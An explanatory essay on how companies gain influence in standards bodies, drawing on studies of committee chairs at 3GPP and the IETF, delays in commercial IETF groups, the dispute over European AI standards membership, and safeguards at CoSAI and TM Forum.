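A committee chair can help a company by answering a question about a standard in its favour. *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021) cites the 1982 US Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*. An executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device was vice-chairman of the society's boiler subcommittee. He and his colleagues helped write a question to the society about devices like the one made by Hydrolevel,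 a competitor. The subcommittee's chairman drafted an unfavourable reply, and the leading maker's salespeople used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device. The standard itself had not changed, but the court held the society liable under antitrust law.

### Who becomes a chair

Baron and Kanevskaia studied whether people become chairs because of their own record or because of their employer. They collected 310,685 attendance records from 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards and admits people as representatives of member companies, and the IETF, which writes internet standards and lets anyone take part as an individual.

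The table covers 2014 to 2017. The top 20 are the organisations that sent the most people to the two bodies' meetings.

| | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share from the top 20 | 52% | 82% | 20% | 37% |
| Average number of earlier meetings | 57 | 113 | 11 | 33 |

Large companies held far more than their share of chair posts, but chairs also had two to three times as much experience as other attendees. When Baron and Kanevskaia compared candidates for the same post, experience and technical record explained most of the large companies' advantage.

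To isolate the employer's effect, the researchers followed people who changed employers, including some whose company had merged with another. People became more likely to get a chair position at the IETF after moving to one of the five most active companies, though the evidence is fairly weak in two of the three tests. The researchers found no consistent effect at 3GPP.

This is surprising, because 3GPP is the body where companies have formal representation. One possible reason is 3GPP's balance rule, under which a group's chair and vice-chair can't come from the same region or group of companies unless nobody else is available. The IETF has no such rule and relies on openness. With only two bodies to compare, Baron and Kanevskaia could not establish that the rule made the difference. Their research centre also receives money from Qualcomm and Intel, which both take part in standards work.

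Anyone can join CoSAI's workstreams, as at the IETF, but free participation alone probably won't stop large companies from leading them. Cequence apparently became co-chair without the usual long record at TM Forum.

Employers can also gain influence by hiring people who already have connections in standards committees, a practice Dokko and Rosenkopf (2010) studied. At 3GPP, a chair who moves to another company needs a letter of support from the new employer, and the group must agree to let the person stay. CoSAI's governance text has no such rule for workstream leads, although the yearly reconfirmation gives the committee a chance to reconsider.

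These studies cover who becomes chair and how companies gain influence. They don't measure whether chairs favour their employers, which would require comparing what committees decide under different chairs.

### Commercial stakes, delay and vague wording

Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured what happens when more companies have money at stake. He studied 2,601 drafts submitted to IETF groups between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial. For each draft, he calculated the private sector's share of email addresses on the group's mailing list.

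Groups with more companies might be slower because their technical problems are harder. To test this, Simcoe compared standards with IETF documents that go through the same process, often in the same group, but are not endorsed as standards. Companies have little reason to fight over these documents. If commercial groups were slower only because their subjects were harder, both kinds of document should have slowed down equally.

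Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, beyond any effect on documents that were not standards. Participation rose by about 30 points in the 1990s, which corresponds to a delay of nearly eight months. A typical standard took 774 days. Drafts by academics and non-profit authors took three to six months longer than others, perhaps because those authors were less able or less willing to compromise. The published version of *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) also linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would benefit.

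In Simcoe's model, each company prefers a standard based on its own technology and holds out for a better result. Some delay is useful because the proposals improve in the meantime. Delay becomes excessive when winning brings private benefits and the winner has no cheap way to compensate the others.

Vendors can often compromise more easily on security guidance than on an internet protocol. Two programs have to use the same message format to communicate, but a guidebook can recommend both a gateway and permission limits, or change a MUST to a SHOULD. Commercial conflict may therefore make guidance vague more often than it makes it late. CoSAI published several substantial papers in its first two years, so slowness does not seem to be its main problem.

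The international AI standards show some evidence of this kind of compromise. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry lobbying had often kept the standards as recommendations, because requirements are expensive to meet. As a result, they contained too few requirements for Europe to use them under the AI Act.

Companies also build support outside the committee that makes the decision. Leiponen's *Competing Through Cooperation* (2008) studied how alliances and industry consortia affected companies' influence at 3GPP. According to Simcoe, she found that a company's position in a network of alliances was correlated with the success of its proposals. A 2006 working-paper version recommended keeping consortia open and their fees low.

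*Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia* (Delcamp and Leiponen, 2012) examined 32 wireless consortia between 2000 and 2005. Companies connected through technical consortia were more likely to cite each other's patents in later patents that a mobile standard required. These connections may have steered their research in the same direction, though companies with similar plans might also have joined the same consortia.

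This research suggests considering a company's roles in different industry bodies together. Cequence co-chairs TM Forum's project and also contributes to guidance on agents from the Center for Internet Security, which publishes security baselines too. If Cequence proposes the same control to both bodies, readers could mistake one company's opinion for agreement between two independent bodies.

### The dispute over European AI standards

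The European committee that argued over ISO/IEC 42001 does not publish its membership. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public pages and identified 143 people who appeared to be members.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
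| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other or unclear | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55% of the people the group found. The group saw no reason to expect bias in its method, but consultants may well advertise such work more than civil servants do. The European Commission put the membership at more than 200, so the search missed at least a quarter of the members. If there were exactly 200 members and none of the other 57 worked for a company or consultancy, business's share would be 39%, still the largest but no longer a majority.

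Head counts can also understate a company's influence. Multinationals can join the national standards bodies of several countries and speak through several delegations. One anonymous expert recalled seeing people from seven countries support the same position, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present their national committee's agreed position, but another expert said that the real influence lies in "how you say things", such as asking for clarification at the right moment.

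The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) describes transparency as a key principle of standard-setting. The Commission accepted that industry had a majority and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. It added that more civil society experts took part than in work on other product safety laws. Corporate Europe Observatory later complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025).

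The stakes are higher on the European committee than at CoSAI or TM Forum, because its standards carry a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. But the committee had non-voting seats for trade unions and consumer groups, while CoSAI and TM Forum reserve no seats for the people whose money or data an agent might lose.

### The case for vendor chairs

Few people understand attacks on agents well, and many of them work for companies that build or protect agents. A committee that excluded them would probably write worse guidance. The engineers who maintain a protocol also know which changes are practical, and CoSAI gave this as its reason for working with Anthropic and MCP's other maintainers.

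Someone also has to pay for the staff time. Suppose running a drafting group costs $100,000 a year. Ten operators would each gain $30,000 from good guidance, so the work is worth $300,000 to them together. None of them will pay for it alone, but a security vendor that expects an extra $200,000 in profit will. Baron and Kanevskaia expect something similar in practice, where companies with moderate stakes leave the leadership to those with the largest.

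Participation may also help with adoption, because a company that helped write a requirement knows how to meet it and would look foolish ignoring it. Uptake of CoSAI's model-signing specification has been slow, however, so the effect may be limited.

Nokia says that a rapporteur, the person who manages the text on one feature, gives up representing the company for a greater good. Nokia's staff hold many such posts, so it has an obvious interest in saying this. But chairs have a personal reason to be fair, because their reputation among other experts stays with them when they change jobs.

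These are good arguments for letting vendors take part and do much of the writing, but weaker ones for letting them decide what the document covers. Although an operator may know less than Cequence about attacks on MCP, it knows better which failures would hurt its customers.

### Which safeguards help

CoSAI requires at least two co-chairs for its steering committee, which makes it harder for one company to control the agenda. But the rules don't require the co-chairs to have different interests. IBM and Anthropic compete in some markets, yet both would probably object to a rule that made model suppliers pay for every successful prompt injection. Two security vendors might likewise agree that everyone needs more security products. A vendor and a customer would make a better pair. Neither Cequence's announcement nor Dasher's post names the other co-chair of TM Forum's project, so they don't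 show whether an operator shares the role.

CoSAI allows each legal entity only one steering committee seat, so IBM's seven names on a paper don't give it seven votes. But this cap applies late in the process and doesn't limit how many of a company's employees can draft. CoSAI also expects every committee member to take part in at least one workstream, so some of the people who vote on a document may have helped write it.

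CoSAI bans solicitation at its meetings, webinars and other events, and it expects members not to use their participation to seek business from people later unless invited. This is meant to let a customer describe a security problem in a meeting without getting a sales call the next day. The rule wouldn't prevent a company from advertising its role in CoSAI, as Cequence did, or from proposing a requirement that suits its product.

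A neutral person could help when companies reach a deadlock. Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* models a dispute in which each side waits for the other to give in. In this model, letting a neutral party break the deadlock can produce a better result than waiting or choosing at random, even if that party doesn't know which proposal is best. CoSAI's non-sponsor committee members could do this job if they are independent of the companies in the dispute.

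Public drafts are probably the most useful safeguard, because they expose influence before the committee votes, when it matters most. Anyone can read CoSAI's repositories and mailing-list archives to find out who proposed a requirement and who objected. If a Cisco employee suggests a control that Cisco sells, a competitor or customer can point this out. This only works if people state their employers and someone outside the vendors has time to read the drafts. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) found that civil society groups, small companies and many delegations from poorer countries lack the time and money to take part in AI standards work.

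TM Forum keeps its drafts private, so its members have to check them for vendor influence themselves. For each requirement, an operator on the project could ask whether a company can meet it without buying a new product, and whether a vendor that would profit from it wrote the first version. TM Forum could keep its drafts private and still help outsiders by publishing the employers of both co-chairs and of each section's main authors.
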